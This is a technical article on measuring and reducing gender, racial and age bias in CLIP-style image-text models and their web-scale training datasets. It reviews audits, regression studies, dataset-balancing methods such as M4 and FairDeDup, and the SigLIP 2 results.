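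The captioning model adds its own associations to the captions. *Exposing and Correcting the Gender Bias in Image Captioning Datasets and Models* (2019) shows that one such model chose gendered words based on activity. It used male words for women riding a bike or playing soccer, and female words for people in kitchens. When the picture gave no clear sign of the person's gender, the model guessed a gender instead of writing "person".

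Better models make fewer such errors, but their captions aren't necessarily less stereotyped. Hirota and colleagues compared nine captioning models on COCO. These are four of them, with the score from the masking test given as the increase over captions written by people:

| Model | Captions with the wrong gender | Increase in the masking score |
|---|---|---|
| NIC, an early model | 14.3% | 3.7 |
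| OSCAR, the most accurate of the nine | 1.4% | 9.2 |
| NIC+, a version with extra training | 12.9% | 7.2 |
| NIC+ with a correction for gender bias | 7.7% | 11.8 |

OSCAR rarely got the gender wrong, but the rest of its captions revealed gender more than NIC's did. Across the models, better captions were only weakly linked to higher scores. The correction in the last row trained the model to base gender words on the person rather than the surroundings. This reduced errors, but the model also began to add words typical of the gender it chose, sometimes for things that weren't in the picture. A builder who checked only the gender words would have seen the drop in errors but missed the added words.

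To find out where the stereotypes came from, Hirota and colleagues covered the person in each image, along with the object most closely linked to gender. Captions from OSCAR still scored 39.0 and those from an older model scored 37.2, far above 25, the score that would mean no trace of gender. Much of the bias therefore came from what the models had learned about language, and someone building an image dataset can't remove that part by choosing different images.

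Models trained on CC3M's own rewritten captions had similar problems. Garcia and colleagues tested two and found that OFA got the gender wrong in 4.3% of captions and ClipCap in 7.9%. Both models' captions made gender and age easier to guess than the original captions did. ClipCap's also made skin tone easier to guess, while OFA's made it slightly harder.

All these captioning models date from 2022 or earlier, and current ones are much better at recognizing what is in an image. The older models' error rates shouldn't be applied to a dataset built today, but the masking test still works. A builder can run it on a few thousand labeled images, once with the original alt-text and once with the new captions, before paying to rewrite several billion captions.

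## Measuring whether a dataset's filtering changes a model's bias

It is hard to tell whether replacing names or filtering image-text pairs makes a CLIP model less biased, because two models rarely differ only in how their data was filtered. In the largest comparison so far, by Ghate and colleagues, models trained on CC12M had the lowest bias scores. Name replacement is one possible reason, but the evidence for it is weak. Studies also disagree about whether larger datasets make bias worse.

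### The embedding association test

An embedding association test measures whether a model places one group closer to pleasant things than another group. It needs two sets of targets, $X$ and $Y$, such as photos of women and photos of men, and two sets of attributes, $A$ and $B$, such as pleasant and unpleasant words. For each target $w$, the test computes how much closer its embedding is to the pleasant set than to the unpleasant one:

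$$s(w,A,B) = \operatorname{mean}_{a \in A}\cos(w,a) - \operatorname{mean}_{b \in B}\cos(w,b)$$

The effect size $d$ is the difference between the two groups' averages, divided by the standard deviation of $s$ over all the targets:

$$d = \frac{\operatorname{mean}_{x \in X}s(x,A,B) - \operatorname{mean}_{y \in Y}s(y,A,B)}{\operatorname{std}_{w \in X \cup Y}\,s(w,A,B)}$$

Here is an example with four invented photos:

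| Photo | Average similarity to pleasant words | Average similarity to unpleasant words | $s$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman 1 | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| Woman 2 | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.02 |
| Man 1 | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.01 |
| Man 2 | 0.20 | 0.21 | −0.01 |

The women average 0.03 and the men 0. The standard deviation of the four values is 0.0208, so $d$ is 0.03 / 0.0208, or about 1.44. This model associates women with pleasant words more than it does men.

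Because of the division, $d$ measures how cleanly the model separates the groups, not how far apart it places them. If every $s$ in the table were ten times smaller, $d$ would still be 1.44. When the groups are the same size, $d$ always lies between −2 and 2.

### 131 models and 26 tests

Ghate and colleagues tested the nine CLIP models that OpenAI released, 29 models trained on English subsets of LAION-5B, and 93 others from OpenCLIP. The models had between 102 million and 5 billion parameters. The 26 tests covered four combinations of targets and attributes, each of which could be text or images.

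The pleasant attributes were 25 words such as "joyful" and 25 pictures of things like lakes and rainbows, all chosen because people had rated them highly. The unpleasant pictures included fires, dead bodies and two Ku Klux Klan rallies. A race test that uses those pictures therefore partly measures which group the model connects with the Klan.

The table shows the number of tests for each comparison and the average effect size across the models. A positive effect size means bias in favor of the group named first.

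| Comparison | Tests | Tests that use personal names | Average $d$ | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers, insects | 4 | 0 | 1.34 | 0.45 |
| Musical instruments, weapons | 4 | 0 | 1.49 | 0.39 |
| European Americans, African Americans | 8 | 4 | 0.25 | 0.55 |
| Women, men | 6 | 2 | 0.36 | 0.46 |
| Young people, old people | 4 | 2 | 0.01 | 0.74 |

The average for age is close to zero because the text and image results cancel out. The models favored the young when the targets were words or names, and the old when the targets were pictures. They also slightly favored African Americans when the test compared pictures of people with pleasant and unpleasant words.

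The researchers then used a regression to estimate how much the training dataset changes $d$ when the architecture, parameter count and dataset size stay the same. The regression didn't work reliably with 26 separate datasets, so they grouped the datasets into ten families. They chose CC12M as the baseline because they expected it to have the lowest bias.

| Training data | Difference in $d$ from CC12M | 95% confidence interval |
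|---|---|---|
| Data Filtering Networks (DFN) | 0.608 | 0.380 to 0.835 |
| CommonPool | 0.399 | 0.191 to 0.608 |
| Merged-2B, a mix of public datasets | 0.396 | 0.145 to 0.646 |
| WebLI | 0.387 | 0.149 to 0.625 |
| DataComp | 0.360 | 0.149 to 0.571 |
| WebImageText | 0.351 | 0.161 to 0.541 |
| LAION | 0.333 | 0.125 to 0.541 |
| MetaCLIP | 0.314 | 0.096 to 0.532 |
| YFCC15M | 0.233 | 0.025 to 0.441 |

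All the differences except YFCC15M's were significant at the paper's threshold of p < 0.01. No architecture had a significant effect at that threshold, nor did the number of parameters.

Ghate and colleagues conclude that filtering data for accuracy tends to raise bias, especially when a neural network does the filtering. Their regression can't establish this, because its baseline, CC12M, is also filtered. Google selected CC12M using rules about images and captions, so the table compares datasets filtered in different ways.

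A better comparison would be with CommonPool, the source of both DataComp-1B and DFN-2B. DFN's coefficient is 0.209 higher than CommonPool's, which fits the conclusion, but DataComp's is 0.039 lower. The paper doesn't test whether either difference is significant, and its CommonPool family combines several versions of the pool.

The regression also treats any increase in $d$ as more bias. In the tests where the models on average favored old people or African Americans, a small increase brings the score closer to zero. In the gender tests, an increase means a stronger preference for women.

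### Did replacing names lower the score?

Ghate and colleagues suggested that replacing the names in CC12M reduced bias, but they didn't test this, and CC12M differs from the other datasets in many other ways. CC12M's low score isn't a result of which baseline they chose, since the estimated differences between datasets would be the same with any baseline.

One problem is that there are few CC12M models, though the paper doesn't report how many. ITRA's *Load Pretrained Multi-modal Weights*, a software documentation page, lists two in an older version of OpenCLIP, "RN50" and "RN50-quickgelu". Both are ResNet-50s, a small convolutional design, while most of the 131 models use transformers to process images.

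The two entries may even be the same trained model. In a copy of OpenCLIP's code on Hugging Face, the plain RN50 entry for YFCC15M loads a file with "quickgelu" in its name, and the CC12M entries may also share a file.

If there were two CC12M models, 52 of the 3,406 scores in the regression came from them. The regression adjusts for differences between tests but not for each model contributing 26 scores. One unusual model could therefore shift the baseline, and the confidence intervals are probably too narrow.

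Eight of the 26 tests also aren't about people. More accurate models associated flowers and instruments more strongly with pleasantness, with correlations between 0.44 and 0.82. A ResNet-50 trained on 12 million pairs is presumably among the least accurate of the 131 models, so it would tend to score lower on these tests whatever its social biases. If another dataset raised $d$ by 0.5 on these eight tests and left the rest unchanged, the average over all 26 would rise by 0.15, almost half of MetaCLIP's coefficient. The paper doesn't give separate coefficients for the tests about people.

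Another eight tests represent groups by personal names. A model trained on captions with few names may not learn which ones are more common among African Americans or older people. It could then get a low score on these tests and still treat photographs of those groups differently. Name replacement might lower the average in this way, but the lower average would be weak evidence of how the model treats people in pictures.

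YFCC15M offers a rough check because it is also small, but its description doesn't mention name replacement. If replacing names were the main reason for CC12M's low score, YFCC15M should look more like the large datasets. Its coefficient of 0.233 is not significant at the paper's threshold but would be at the more common 0.05 (p = 0.028). Its confidence interval includes values close to zero as well as the coefficients of LAION and WebImageText, so the result is compatible with either explanation.

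A direct experiment would need fairly few resources. A research group could take 12 million random pairs from a dataset that still has its names, replace the names in one copy, and train several models on each version. The six tests that use pictures of people would be the most informative.

### From counts in the data to bias in the model

A builder can also look for bias in the dataset itself. Girrbach and colleagues used an object detector to find 276.8 million people in LAION-400M. They discarded those whose bounding boxes were less than 30 pixels wide or high and labeled the perceived gender and race or ethnicity of the remaining 199.9 million.

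Men outnumbered women by 42% to 35%. The classifier labeled about 28% of the people as White, roughly four times the share labeled Black, the next largest group. It couldn't assign a race or ethnicity to more than half of them.

To find links with crime, the researchers searched the captions for 63 words. They had expanded a list from Hamidieh, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Implicit Social Biases in Vision-Language Models*. The share of each group among the matching images differed from its share in the whole dataset as follows:

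| Group | Change in share among images with crime words |
|---|---|
| Men | +57% |
| Middle Eastern | +206% |
| Black | +51% |
| Southeast Asian | +20% |
| Latino | +19% |
| South Asian | +13% |
| White | −22% |
| East Asian | −22% |

These are relative changes, so +206% means the Middle Eastern share roughly tripled. Hamidieh and colleagues found a matching pattern in models. When they used CLIP to search a set of face photos for "terrorist", most of the results were Middle Eastern men.

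Girrbach and colleagues tested how closely a model's gender bias follows such counts, using a score like $d$ for 2,261 social roles and occupations. A straight-line prediction from the counts accounted for 71% of the variation between words when the test pictures came from LAION-400M, 64% with a separate set of photos of people, and 57% with a set of faces. The results were similar for 12 CLIP models. Curved lines accounted for only one to three percentage points more, so most of the remaining variation must have another source, such as words that often occur together.

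For Stable Diffusion, the researchers generated images for each word and counted the women in them. The linear fit accounted for 63 to 64% of the variation, even though these models were trained on parts of LAION-5B rather than LAION-400M.

The researchers compared words within one dataset, without changing the data and retraining a model, so a good fit doesn't mean that balancing the counts would remove 60 to 70% of the bias. But the fit does suggest a quick way to check a filter before training. If the share of women among pictures captioned "surgeon" falls from 20% to 12% after filtering, the trained model will probably associate the word more strongly with men.

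### Labels based on appearance

These counts depend on labels a classifier predicts from an image, which may not match how the people pictured would describe themselves. The gender labels also leave out anyone who is neither a man nor a woman. Girrbach and colleagues acknowledge both problems and say their labels are for studying groups, not individuals.

Two people checked the labels on 648 images. The gender classifier never confused men with women, but it sometimes guessed a gender from clothing when the person was mostly hidden. For race and ethnicity, agreement between the people and the classifier was 0.638 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Agreement between the two people was only slightly higher, at 0.654, so a better classifier wouldn't eliminate the disagreement.

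The large figure for Middle Eastern people needs particular caution. The researchers found training examples for each group by searching LAION-400M captions for related words, such as country names, and kept only people whom three AI models labeled the same way. Even so, news photos from a war could have taught the classifier to treat soldiers or ruins as signs that someone is Middle Eastern. It would then label too many people in pictures with violent captions as Middle Eastern.

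Shared errors could also make the link between data and models look stronger than it is. The gender classifier is a fine-tuned SigLIP model, which learned from web images and captions much as CLIP did. If both treat a suit as a sign of a man, the classifier's counts and CLIP's associations will agree partly because the two models share this error.

Dominguez-Catena, Paternain and Galar (2026), in *Unmasking LAION-5B*, show how much the choice of classifier matters. They tried to download about a million images from the research version of Re-LAION-5B and got 464,161. They found 79,902 faces large enough to analyze and labeled them with two programs:

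| | FairFace | DeepFace |
|---|---|---|
| Male faces | 57 to 61% | more than 70% |
| Largest age group | 20 to 29 | 30 to 39 |
| Middle Eastern faces | more than DeepFace | fewer than FairFace |
| Asian faces | fewer than DeepFace | more than FairFace |

The sampling error was at most about half a percentage point, far less than the difference between the programs. In both programs' results, men outnumbered women, and White people made up 50 to 60% of the faces. Women were overrepresented among the young and men among the old, and angry faces were disproportionately male and happy faces disproportionately female.

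Dominguez-Catena and colleagues also found little difference between the English and multilingual parts of the dataset. The multilingual part was somewhat more racially diverse but had an even higher proportion of men, so adding other languages doesn't necessarily balance the numbers of men and women.

A builder who measures a dataset before and after filtering should use the same classifier both times and look at the change. Repeating the measurement with a second classifier helps show whether the change is real.

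### From 400 million pairs to 2 billion

Many studies of dataset size compare models trained on LAION-400M with those trained on LAION-2B-en. The audit *On Hate Scaling Laws For Data-Swamps* (2023) concluded that racist classifications get worse as the dataset grows, particularly for Black men. *The Dark Side of Dataset Scaling* (Birhane, Dehdashtian and colleagues, 2024) found that the effect of dataset size depends on the model.

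The test used 597 portraits from the Chicago Face Database. The people pictured all wear the same gray T-shirt and chose their own race and gender labels. Each model matched every portrait with one of eight labels, including "human being", "gorilla", "thief", "criminal" and "suspicious person". The table shows how often three models labeled Black and White men "criminal".

| Model | Training pairs | Black men | White men | Gap in percentage points | Ratio |
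|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 400 million | 89.0% | 62.6% | 26.4 | 1.4 |
| ViT-B/16 | 2 billion | 49.5% | 26.9% | 22.6 | 1.8 |
| ViT-B/32 | 400 million | 99.5% | 89.3% | 10.2 | 1.1 |
| ViT-B/32 | 2 billion | 79.6% | 33.3% | 46.2 | 2.4 |
| ViT-L/14 | 400 million | 12.4% | 8.1% | 4.3 | 1.5 |
| ViT-L/14 | 2 billion | 77.4% | 61.3% | 16.1 | 1.3 |

The paper's summary reports increases for ViT-L/14 of 65% for Black men and 69% for Latino men, but these are percentage points. For Black men, the larger dataset made the label more than six times as common.

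With more data, ViT-B/32 labeled fewer Black men as criminals, but the gap between Black and White men grew from 10 to 46 percentage points. ViT-L/14 labeled far more men in both groups as criminals, but the ratio between the groups fell. Whether scale increased bias therefore depends on the measure used, which could be the number of harmful labels, the gap or the ratio.

The increase for ViT-L/14 also comes largely from a switch between two crime-related labels. For Black men, "criminal" rose by about 63 points while "suspicious person" fell by about 65. For White women, both labels rose and "human being" fell by 56 points. With the larger dataset, the combined rate of the two crime-related labels hardly changed for Black men and rose a lot for White women. But the rate for Black men had little room to rise, since nearly all their portraits already got one of these labels.

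Birhane and colleagues warn against focusing on particular numbers, because a different list of labels or a synonym for "human being" could easily reverse the result. They argue that racist outputs were hard to avoid even in a simple test with standard settings. The table supports this argument, but not a general rule that more data makes CLIP more racist.

*Data Matters Most* (Al Sahili, Patras and Purver, 2025) tried to separate the effects of model size, dataset size and data source. It measured skew, the relative difference between how often two groups get a label. If a model gives a crime-related label to 6% of men and 2% of women, the skew is (6 − 2) / 2 = 2. Rates of 0.3% and 0.1% also give a skew of 2, so a few pictures can change the score a lot when a label is rare.

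With five times as much LAION data, skew rose in 14 of 24 comparisons and fell in 10, which contradicts the paper's claim that "every measured bias metric moves in the wrong direction". The comparisons, taken from the paper's own results table, cover two model sizes, two sets of test pictures and six measures. On one set of pictures, ViT-L/14's gender skew for crime labels fell from 3.10 to 1.24, while its race skew rose from 2.18 to 4.64.

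The evidence for harm is somewhat stronger for crime labels alone, where skew rose in 6 of 8 comparisons. For labels about warmth and assertiveness, skew rose in 8 of 16.

The paper is also inconsistent about data sources. Its abstract says LAION-trained models are fairer on gender than OpenAI's, but a later section says they are more biased. The table mostly supports the later section, because at 400 million pairs the LAION models had more gender skew in eight of 12 comparisons. The race comparisons were almost evenly divided.

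Ghate and colleagues report that dataset size had no significant effect in their regression. The estimate was slightly positive, with a p-value of 0.037, which would be significant at the usual threshold of 0.05. They note that an earlier comparison of nine CLIP models had linked larger datasets to less gender bias.

These results conflict partly because the studies measure different things. A pleasantness score averaged over flowers, weapons and people can stay the same while a model labels more faces as criminal. Ghate's regression also cannot cleanly separate the effect of dataset size from that of dataset source, because size hardly varies within some families. For example, all nine WebImageText models were trained on 400 million pairs.

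Comparing LAION-400M with LAION-2B-en doesn't isolate the effect of dataset size either. LAION used a lower CLIP-score threshold and a larger crawl for LAION-2B-en. Judging by their file names, the models trained on LAION-2B-en also saw more than twice as many examples, counting repeats.

A clean test of dataset size would train models on random samples of different sizes from one dataset. The proportions of men and women in each occupation would stay roughly the same across samples, so any change in bias would come from how well the model learns those proportions. Someone expanding a real dataset has more reason to worry about the content of the new image-text pairs than about their number.

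### Bias in embeddings and bias in use

People who use CLIP rarely look at its embeddings directly, so a high bias score in them matters only if the bias carries over into search results, captions or answers, as it does in some uses. *Biases Propagate in Encoder-based Vision-Language Models* (Ghate, Charlesworth and colleagues, 2025) tested three models on searches that need no further training.

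One experiment measured how closely the model associated each face with 25 pleasant and 25 unpleasant words. It then used each face to search about 20,000 words, each in a neutral sentence such as "This is the word happy", and computed the average pleasantness of the top 500 results. Faces with more negative associations also tended to retrieve more unpleasant words. Across 114 such analyses, the correlation between the association score and the average pleasantness of the results averaged 0.83.

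A strong correlation is unsurprising, because the same similarities between embeddings determine both numbers. Ghate, Charlesworth and colleagues reply that it isn't automatic, since it was weaker for groups that appear less often in training data. But their correlations compare items within one model, so they don't prove that a model with a lower average $d$ gives less biased search results than another model.

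In *From Global to Local*, Ramos, Hirota and colleagues (2025) chose ten CLIP models with similar accuracy but different levels of bias and compared them after further training. They connected each one to the same language model, kept both models unchanged, and trained the connection to write captions and answer questions about pictures.

The researchers computed 28 correlations between bias before and after this training, using several measures of gender, skin tone and ethnicity. None was significant, and the strongest was 0.61 (p = 0.06).

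They suggest that the training made the systems more alike, because every connection had to fit the same language model. The average similarity between the systems' embedding spaces rose from 0.940 to 0.994. This explanation is plausible, but they go too far in calling CLIP's original bias "largely irrelevant". With only ten models, a correlation has to reach about 0.65 to be significant, so the study could easily have missed a moderate effect.

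A company that uses CLIP to search a photo library can learn something from an embedding association test. If CLIP is only one component of a chatbot that answers questions about photos, the company should test the chatbot.

The choice of test pictures matters in both cases. Ramos and colleagues also sorted images of people into groups such as sports, music and guitars, and compared 29 CLIP models on each group. The model with the fourth-lowest gender bias overall had the highest bias on pictures with guitars. The models' bias on sports pictures was almost unrelated to their overall bias. A sports agency would learn more from testing a model on its own photos than from a general ranking.

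### Testing one filter at a time

A builder can measure how a filter changes bias by training one model on the unfiltered data and another on the filtered data, with the same architecture and number of training examples. *FairDeDup* (Slyman, 2024) used this approach to test deduplication, which saves computing time by removing images that are too similar to others in the dataset. In some cases, deduplication increased gender disparities in the trained model. A modified version that took social groups into account reduced the added bias without lowering overall performance.

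The same comparison would work for a CLIP-score threshold, an NSFW filter or name replacement. A builder should train at least three models on each version of the dataset, because two models can differ by chance even when trained on the same data. If the spread between models trained on the same version is as large as the difference between versions, the experiment hasn't shown an effect.

The tests also need to cover groups other than the one the builder had in mind. Hamidieh and colleagues found that correcting a CLIP model for gender bias could significantly increase its racial bias. Filtering a dataset to reduce one bias could likewise increase another, and an average over all groups might hide the increase.

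## Balancing social groups instead of deleting them

A builder can keep group words in captions and change which pairs the model trains on, so that groups appear equally often, both overall and in each role. This lets the builder choose the proportions, which OpenAI's reweighting for DALL·E 2 did not. In *CLIP the Bias*, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues trained more than 150 models to test how well this works.

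### The two constraints in M4

Their algorithm, M4 (Multi-Modal Moment Matching), gives each image-text pair a weight $q$ between 0 and 1, which is the probability of keeping it. For a given pair, $s_k$ is 1 if group $k$ is present and 0 if not, and $\pi_k$ is the share of the data that the builder wants group $k$ to have. To remove representation bias, the weights must satisfy

$$\left|E[q\,(s_k-\pi_k)]\right| \le \epsilon_R$$

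for every group, where $E$ is the average over the dataset and $\epsilon_R$ is a small tolerance. If $\epsilon_R$ is zero, group $k$ makes up exactly $\pi_k$ of the pairs that remain.

To remove association bias, M4 also needs to know whether a pair contains a concept $r$, such as an occupation. It sets $y_r$ to 1 if so and to 0 if not, and requires

$$\left|E[q\,(s_k-\pi_k)\,y_r]\right| \le \epsilon_D$$

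for every group and concept. Group $k$ must then have the same share among the pairs with the concept as in the whole dataset. If women are half of the people and half of the pilots, knowing that a photo shows a woman doesn't make a pilot any more or less likely.

Suppose a dataset has 800 photos, each of one man or woman who is either a pilot or a nurse, and the target is half men and half women.

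| | Photos | Weight | Photos kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Male pilots | 400 | 0.25 | 100 |
| Female pilots | 100 | 1 | 100 |
| Male nurses | 100 | 1 | 100 |
| Female nurses | 200 | 0.5 | 100 |

Before balancing, men make up 62.5% of the photos, and 80% of the men are pilots, compared with 33% of the women. After balancing, half of each group are pilots. If $s_k$ marks men, the pilots' total for the association constraint is 0.25 × 400 × 0.5 − 1 × 100 × 0.5 = 0, as required.

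Balancing removes half the photos in this example, because with only 100 female pilots and 100 male nurses, no weights between 0 and 1 can meet both constraints and keep more than 400. M4 also allows weights above 1, which count a photo more than once in training, but Alabdulmohsin and colleagues preferred to drop pairs because earlier research had found that this tends to work better. On real web data they dropped only about 10%, presumably because most pairs show no person or none of the listed occupations.

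M4 labels each image with a classifier and each caption by searching for certain words. It keeps the two sets of labels separate because CLIP learns by matching images with text. If the caption says "doctor" and only the image shows that the person is a woman, M4 still counts the connection between women and doctors.

The researchers also made a version of the data that balances gender against proxies, or things that can stand in for it. For example, cockpits look like machinery, so a model may still associate pilots with men if machines appear mostly with men elsewhere in the data. The researchers used a language model to list 42 objects that might link gender to occupations, including briefcases, scrubs and helmets.

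### What happened to each kind of bias

The team trained most of the models on a billion pairs from the English part of Google's WebLI dataset. The models came in two sizes, with about 30 million and 100 million parameters per encoder. The team trained three models for each setup.

To measure representation bias, the researchers showed each model 8,000 ImageNet pictures, few of which contain people, and compared the probabilities it gave to "man" and "woman". When a picture has no evidence about gender, the two should be equal. Balancing the training data reduced the gap between them, but training on more data barely did. Also balancing the proxies reduced it further, particularly in models with large embeddings trained on a lot of data.

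"CLIP the Bias" used three sets of photos of people to measure association bias, meaning how much more strongly each model connected an occupation with one gender than the other. Without balancing, longer training made this bias worse. Balancing reduced it, but adding the proxies gave a worse result than balancing gender and occupation alone, probably because M4 can't satisfy all the extra constraints at once and so meets the original ones less exactly. Leaving the proxies out is therefore better for a builder who cares mainly about occupations.

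The balanced models still distinguished men from women about as well as the others, with no statistically significant difference. This is the main advantage of balancing groups over deleting group words.

### Fine-tuning on balanced data

Retraining a model from scratch is expensive, so the team tested whether brief training on balanced data would be enough. They switched some models from ordinary to balanced data, or the reverse, after 10% or 90% of their training.

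Representation bias depended heavily on the data used last in training. Using balanced data for the final 10% of training effectively reduced the bias, but switching from balanced to ordinary data for the final 10% undid much of the benefit. The improvement would therefore probably fade if a user fine-tuned the model on an unbalanced photo collection.

Association bias changed more slowly. It depended on how much of the training used balanced data, and when that data appeared made little difference. Training briefly on balanced data at the end therefore leaves most of the link between gender and occupation in place, and Alabdulmohsin and colleagues recommend balancing the data from the start.

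### Better at objects, worse at finding people

Balancing improved the models' average accuracy at classifying images but made them worse at matching images with captions. The researchers traced both effects to the number of people in the data. M4 had dropped so many pairs with people that an object detector's "adult" labels fell by about 25%. ImageNet has few pictures of people, while about 40% of the COCO pictures used in the matching test have captions that mention people. Randomly dropping pairs with people, without balancing, produced the same pattern.

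The 40% figure is somewhat too high because the keyword search also counted a cat that "grooms itself" and a dog and cat sharing a "moment", which contains "mom". But the random-dropping experiment doesn't depend on that count. A builder should therefore test a balanced model on pictures of people as well as on ImageNet.

The loss disappeared in a later experiment with SigLIP. The team removed pairs whose captions matched their images poorly, then trained one model with balancing and proxies and one without, each on 10 billion examples. To measure association bias, they gave each model a picture of a man and one of a woman and tested which one it matched to an occupation such as nurse. The table shows the largest gap for any occupation.

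| | Without balancing | With balancing |
|---|---|---|
| Gender gap, FairFace (faces) | 38.8 points | 29.9 points |
| Gender gap, UTKFace (faces) | 38.2 points | 33.7 points |
| Gender gap, MIAP (everyday scenes) | 28.4 points | 20.5 points |
| ImageNet accuracy | 77.0% | 77.5% |
| COCO, correct caption among the top five | 86.0% | 87.1% |
| COCO, correct image among the top five | 73.4% | 73.7% |

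Gains of half a point or a point are too small to show that balancing improves quality, but they suggest that it doesn't have to reduce quality. The experiment can't show why the loss disappeared, because the filter, the type of model and the length of training all changed at once.

Much of the bias remains after balancing. On FairFace, the balanced model picked one gender about 65% of the time for the most skewed occupation, compared with 69% without balancing. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues conclude that balancing helps but isn't enough to ensure that a model behaves fairly in use, and that builders should combine it with corrections during or after training.

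They found support for this in a small test on census records. The rates at which a model predicted high income for men and women differed by 18.6 percentage points. Balancing the data reduced the gap to 9.1 points, while a method that changed the training itself reduced it to 1.0.

### SigLIP 2

Google then used M4 in a model family that it released to the public. Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues (2025), in *SigLIP 2*, applied it to WebLI and drew 90% of the training pairs from English web pages. The resulting models had much less representation bias than their predecessors:

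| Model | Image size in pixels | SigLIP | SigLIP 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| B/16 | 224 | 36.6% | 17.2% |
| B/16 | 256 | 35.6% | 19.4% |
| L/16 | 256 | 35.5% | 7.3% |
| So400m/14 | 224 | 33.3% | 7.4% |

A score of 35.5% means the model associated random pictures with men rather than women about 85.5% of the time. A score of 7.3% means it did so about 57% of the time.

SigLIP 2 also differs from SigLIP in its training methods and mix of languages, and Tschannen and colleagues didn't train a version without M4. The languages probably aren't the reason for the drop, since an older multilingual SigLIP scored 37.3%. M4 is the most plausible cause, but the table can't show how much of the drop it caused.

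The smaller B/16 models improved less, even though size had made little difference in the original SigLIP. They went through an extra final training stage, in which another model chose the training pairs. Representation bias is sensitive to the last data a model trains on, so this stage may have undone some of the balancing.

The paper gives no results for association bias, which M4 was also meant to reduce. A different disparity, the gap between income groups in accuracy on household objects such as stoves and toothbrushes, hardly changed. For L/16, it went from 32.0 to 31.1 points. M4 had balanced gender, so there was little reason for it to help the model recognize objects in poor homes.

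### Choosing which duplicate to keep

Dataset builders can also take social groups into account when they remove duplicates. SemDeDup clusters images by their CLIP embeddings and treats very similar images within a cluster as duplicates. From each set of duplicates, it keeps the image farthest from the cluster's center. Slyman's team used it to remove half of the 375 million LAION-400M pairs they could still download.

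The rule doesn't depend on who is in the picture, so it can remove some images of smaller groups. When the team tried it on a labeled set of photos, the share of people who weren't labeled masculine fell from 32.9% to 31.9%.

FairDeDup changes only which image is kept from each set of duplicates. The dataset builder writes descriptions of social groups, and FairDeDup used 110 combinations of gender, age, skin tone, race and ethnicity. Within each cluster, it tracks which description the saved images match least, then saves the image that best matches that description from the next set of duplicates. In a cluster of doctors with few women, it would favor a photo of a female doctor. Because it treats each cluster separately, it can't make up for missing female doctors by keeping more female nurses.

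The team trained CLIP models on all three versions of the data and compared how well they recognized people in 52 categories, mostly occupations. The gaps below are percentage-point differences in the share of people recognized correctly.

| | Full dataset | SemDeDup | FairDeDup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men and women, average gap | 10.4 | 11.3 | 10.9 |
| Men and women, largest gap | 30.3 | 34.6 | 29.8 |
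| Light and dark skin, average gap | 10.0 | 11.2 | 10.5 |
| Light and dark skin, largest gap | 35.4 | 34.2 | 32.0 |
| Middle-aged and young, average gap | 6.3 | 5.9 | 7.5 |
| Middle-aged and old, average gap | 9.8 | 9.6 | 8.7 |
| ImageNet, correct label among the top five | 89.9% | 89.7% | 89.7% |

FairDeDup offset nearly half of the increase in the average gender gap and all of the increase in the largest one, but it widened the average gap between middle-aged and young people. Image searches gave similar results. The overrepresented gender exceeded its fair share by about 13% with the full data, 17% with SemDeDup and 13% with FairDeDup. For age, the excess rose from about 27% with the full data to 34% with FairDeDup.

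Some of the difference from the full dataset may come from shorter training rather than from removing duplicates. Every model made 16 passes over its data, so those trained on half the pairs also saw half as many examples. The comparison between SemDeDup and FairDeDup doesn't have this problem.

FairDeDup also depends on how the images are clustered. If male and female dancers fall into separate clusters, it can't choose between men and women in either one.

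### Labels that people didn't choose

M4 requires labels for the social groups of the people in each picture. At this scale only software can do the labeling, and it judges people by their appearance, as it did when Girrbach and colleagues audited LAION-400M. If the software fails to recognize women in flight suits, M4 will count too few female pilots and discard more male ones than necessary. A file of guesses about people's ethnicity is also sensitive in itself.

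One reply is that balancing uses the labels only to adjust totals, so it can tolerate some individual mistakes, but not errors that fall mainly on one group. A builder can also delete the labels after choosing the pairs. FairDeDup needs no labels, but it relies on how CLIP represents each group. Slyman's team acknowledges this and argues that keeping the bias of the full dataset is better than adding to it.

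The categories are also crude. *CLIP the Bias* tests only two perceived genders. M4 can handle any number of overlapping groups, and one demonstration balanced gender and age together. But each group adds constraints. Two groups and 50 concepts require 102 constraints, and adding ten skin tones raises the total to 612. The experiment with proxies suggests that adding constraints can make the most important ones harder to meet.

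### Proxies that nobody listed

Balancing only breaks links between things that have labels. A model can still use the colors in a picture, a person's distance from an object, or a combination such as a dog, a pizza and a couch, even if each of the three appears equally often with men and women. Hirota, Andrews and colleagues (2024), in *Resampled Datasets Are Not Enough*, tested this on 28,487 COCO photos with several image classifiers. They covered the people in the test pictures and counted how often each model still guessed "man" or "woman". These are the results for one of them, ResNet-50:

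| Training photos | Guesses for the favored gender per guess for the other | Precision at recognizing objects |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 6.3 | 66.4% |
| Balanced by repeating photos | 3.8 | 62.6% |
| Balanced by dropping photos | 2.0 | 58.3% |
| People replaced with generated ones | 1.1 | 66.0% |

For the last row, the team used an image generator to make two versions of each scene, one with a new man and one with a new woman, so everything else in the picture occurred equally often with both. This also deals with unlisted proxies and lowers precision only slightly. But the team generated 30 candidates per gender for each photo and kept the best, which would mean generating 60 billion images for a dataset of a billion photos. Dropping photos also hurts a dataset this small far more than one with billions of pairs.

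Adding more proxies to the list isn't a safe solution either. *CLIP the Bias* warns in an appendix that balancing an incomplete list can sometimes strengthen the link it is supposed to break. Schrouff, Bellot and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness*, show that balancing often fails to selectively remove the unwanted dependency, and that it can interfere with other corrections, such as penalties added during training. Builders who follow the advice to combine balancing with other methods should therefore test the combination itself, even if each method reduces bias on its own.

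### Matching the world or an ideal

Some argue that the target shares $\pi_k$ should match real-world proportions, so that a search for pilots returns roughly the mix of people who fly planes. Others argue that a model trained this way will learn current inequalities as defaults and predict "man" when the pilot's face isn't visible.

A reply to the first view is that unbalanced web data doesn't match the world either, because it reflects which pictures people publish and which ones get through the filters. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues make a narrower argument for equal treatment, that a model shouldn't favor either gender when the picture contains no evidence about it. This argument applies better to a picture of an empty cockpit than to a search for pilots, where the user may want realistic proportions.

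M4's association constraint limits the choice of targets because it uses the same target proportion $\pi_k$ for every concept. If the target for women is 40%, women must be 40% of the pilots and 40% of the nurses. To match real workforces, a builder would need a separate target for each occupation and reliable statistics to set it.

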